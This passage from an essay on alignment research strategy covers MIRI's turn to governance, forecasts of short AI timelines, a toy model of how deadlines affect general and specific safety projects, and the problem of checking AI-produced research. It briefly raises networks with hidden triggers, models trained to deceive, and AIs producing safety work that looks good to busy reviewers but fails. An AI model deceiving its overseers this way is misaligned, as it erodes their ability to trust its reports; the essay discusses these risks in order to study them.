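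The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, pursued generality further than almost anyone, then largely stopped. It promoted "agent foundations", the search for mathematical principles that apply to any capable agent. MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* says the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

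A comment under *The Field of AI Alignment* complains that many people took MIRI's retreat as proof that every approach of this kind is doomed. MIRI's stated reason was narrower. It still funds some technical research, but doubts that such work "will have time to bear fruit" unless policy provides more time. An agreement that extended the deadline would therefore make the work more likely to be finished.

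### Shorter deadlines and cheaper theory

Recent forecasts leave much less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the member who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

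Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

Shorter deadlines reduce the chance of success most for long projects. Suppose the specific project needs one discovery and the general project needs three in sequence, with discoveries in each project coming at random times but at a steady average rate. The rates are set so that each project has the same chance of succeeding by the original deadline as before.

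| Situation | Chance that the specific project finishes | Chance that the general project finishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original deadline | 40% | 5% |
| Half as much time | 23% | 0.8% |
| Half as much time, but all research is four times as fast | 64% | 23% |

Halving the time cuts the general project's chance of finishing by a factor of about six, and the specific project's by a factor of less than two. A shorter deadline also leaves less time for the architecture to change, which further favours specific work. If AI makes research four times as fast, the general project's chance of finishing rises by more than it fell.

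The two kinds of research may not speed up equally. Theory needs little besides thinking and checking, whereas experiments on large models need computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If theory became four times as fast and experiments did not speed up, each project would have a 23 percent chance of finishing by the earlier deadline. With the original odds of an architecture change, the general project would be worth about 0.21 and the specific one about 0.11.

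AI has already greatly reduced the effort that some theoretical work takes. Besides the work on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 quantum-computing conjecture by the third day. But mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely. ARC still doesn't know what form an explanation of a trained network should take, so its researchers cannot yet give an AI the whole problem to solve.

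If AI labour speeds up research, a short deadline also protects specific methods less, because a year at twice the old pace could bring two years' worth of new designs. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most to recent gains in capability, and that developers trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This makes planning safety work only for larger versions of today's systems look riskier. But algorithmic progress includes better data and training recipes as well as new architectures, so it doesn't show that transformers are about to disappear.

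*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* warns of the opposite imbalance, in which vast numbers of AIs improve capabilities while safety research still moves at human speed. Developers would have to hold capabilities back or hope alignment turned out to be easy. One way to hold them back is Pachocki's proposal that companies commit not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If they kept that commitment, slow theoretical projects would have a better chance of finishing.

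### Checking that a result matters

A proof checker can confirm that an AI's theorem is true, but people still have to decide whether it is relevant. If an AI proved ARC's matching sampling principle for every kind of random network, the proof could be correct and still not help with a trained network that contains a hidden trigger, because random networks have none.

Experiments can have the same fault. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that a study may depend on a wrong assumption that the researchers never noticed making, so that they measure something other than what they intended. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the mistake, so someone has to think about what the measurement means. People have a worse record of reaching agreement by argument than by experiment or proof. General safety research depends heavily on such arguments, because researchers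 must choose definitions of deception, harm or a world model before they can prove anything about them.

Wentworth fears that AIs will produce safety research that looks good to a busy reader but fails when the paradigm next changes. He thinks people can't recognise research that will last unless they understand the problem well themselves, so they can't leave all of the research to AI. Greenblatt thinks people might instead test an AI's judgement on other work and, if it does well, trust it to choose the research.

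If an AI proposed a general estimator, researchers could check it by running it on the small trained networks in *AlgZoo*, then on a transformer and a recurrent network, and comparing its answers with those from sampling. A general definition of deception would be harder to check. Researchers could try it on models they had trained to deceive, but they would still have to judge whether it covered the ways a more capable system might mislead them.
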